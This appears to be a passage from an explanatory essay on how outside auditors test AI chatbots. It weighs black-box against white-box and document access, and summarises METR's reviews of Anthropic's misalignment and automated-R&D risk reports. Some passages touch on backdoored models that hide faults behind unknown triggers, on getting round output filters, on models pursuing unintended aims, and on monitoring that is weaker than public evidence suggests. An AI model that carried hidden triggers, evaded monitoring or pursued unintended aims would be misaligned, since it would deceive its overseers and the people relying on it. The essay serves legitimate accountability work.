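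For now, auditors of chatbots have to rely on simpler precautions, such as spreading their questions over many ordinary accounts, places and days, and varying the wording. They can also test for special treatment directly by dividing the questions at random between an account the company knows about and accounts it doesn't. Suppose the product fails 20% of 200 questions from the known account and 35% of 200 from the others. The margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The auditors would still need to rule out differences between the accounts, such as their location.

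### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that questions and answers alone are a poor basis for judging an AI system. People can type far more things into a chatbot than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which inputs matter. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden fault that appears only when a message contains a certain trigger. Auditors who don't know the trigger can easily miss the fault, even after asking a million ordinary questions.

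Black-box auditors also can't test the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that blocked the model's answer. The difference matters because someone who got round the filter might then get the instructions from the model.

Casper and colleagues recommend two kinds of deeper access. White-box access covers the model itself, including its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With these, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, instead of trying prompts one by one. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it has harmful abilities that its safety training only hid. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's documents, data, code and internal test results. Auditors can use these to trace a fault to a decision or avoid repeating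 tests the company has already done well.

A company could give auditors white-box access without handing over the model, by letting them run their tests on its own computers with no way to copy the weights. But as of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone much beyond asking it questions and reading its answers.

The strongest argument for black-box tests is that they examine what people actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access the necessary minimum, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Auditors can try new inputs as they think of them and use the same method on any product, however it works inside. The paper's claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice is too strong, because an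 API can behave differently from the app and a company might treat an auditor differently from a customer.

Outsiders also need only an account to test most consumer products. They don't have to ask permission or let the company read a draft, so they can test products from companies that would never have given them inside access. When even ordinary use requires the seller's consent, the seller can refuse, as Thomson Reuters did with the legal researchers.

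The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that some audits need more than the minimum access and asks which ones. The access needed depends on the claim being tested. A journalist with a free account is better placed to find out how often ChatGPT misquotes the BBC than a researcher with the weights, which contain neither the search tool nor the app's hidden instructions. Inspecting Claude's weights wouldn't have revealed the bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning. But no number of chats could rule out a backdoor or show whether staff ignored a warning.

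### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had some of this deeper access. In October 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covered misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the report's internal version. But that version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

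Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which nobody could have learned by chatting with Claude.

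However, readers have to trust METR's judgement because the public can't look at Anthropic's withheld examples, whereas the Stanford audit of search engines published its annotations so that anyone who doubts a rating can look it up. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its feedback led only to minor changes and did not affect their conclusions. The veto is still a weakness, because readers might never hear of a review that a company had blocked.

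METR soon had much wider access, but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and independent readers might have drawn different conclusions from it.

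The private data did make a difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Deep access doesn't always require this much secrecy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR says no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions that the report points out.

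Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it keeps some information secret because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, because it is commercially sensitive. It has therefore started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and lets METR publish the results of its risk assessments. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. These terms are sensible, but Anthropic decides who gets access and could presumably end it.

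### Levels of assurance

Because auditors' access varies so much, some researchers want a standard way to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Brundage and colleagues' 2026 proposal for auditing the most advanced AI developers has four "AI Assurance Levels", and each higher level gives more confidence in the findings. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for these developers generally and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

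A level describes how thorough an audit was, so a company could receive a high level even if its audit results were terrible. People may well misread the level as a safety grade, especially if companies advertise it. The scale is also of little use for the consumer audits that most people read about, because it assumes that auditors have access to non-public information.

Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state what access they had and what methods they used. A broadcaster or consumer group could do this in one sentence at the top of its report, such as "We used free accounts in June 2025 and saw only the answers."
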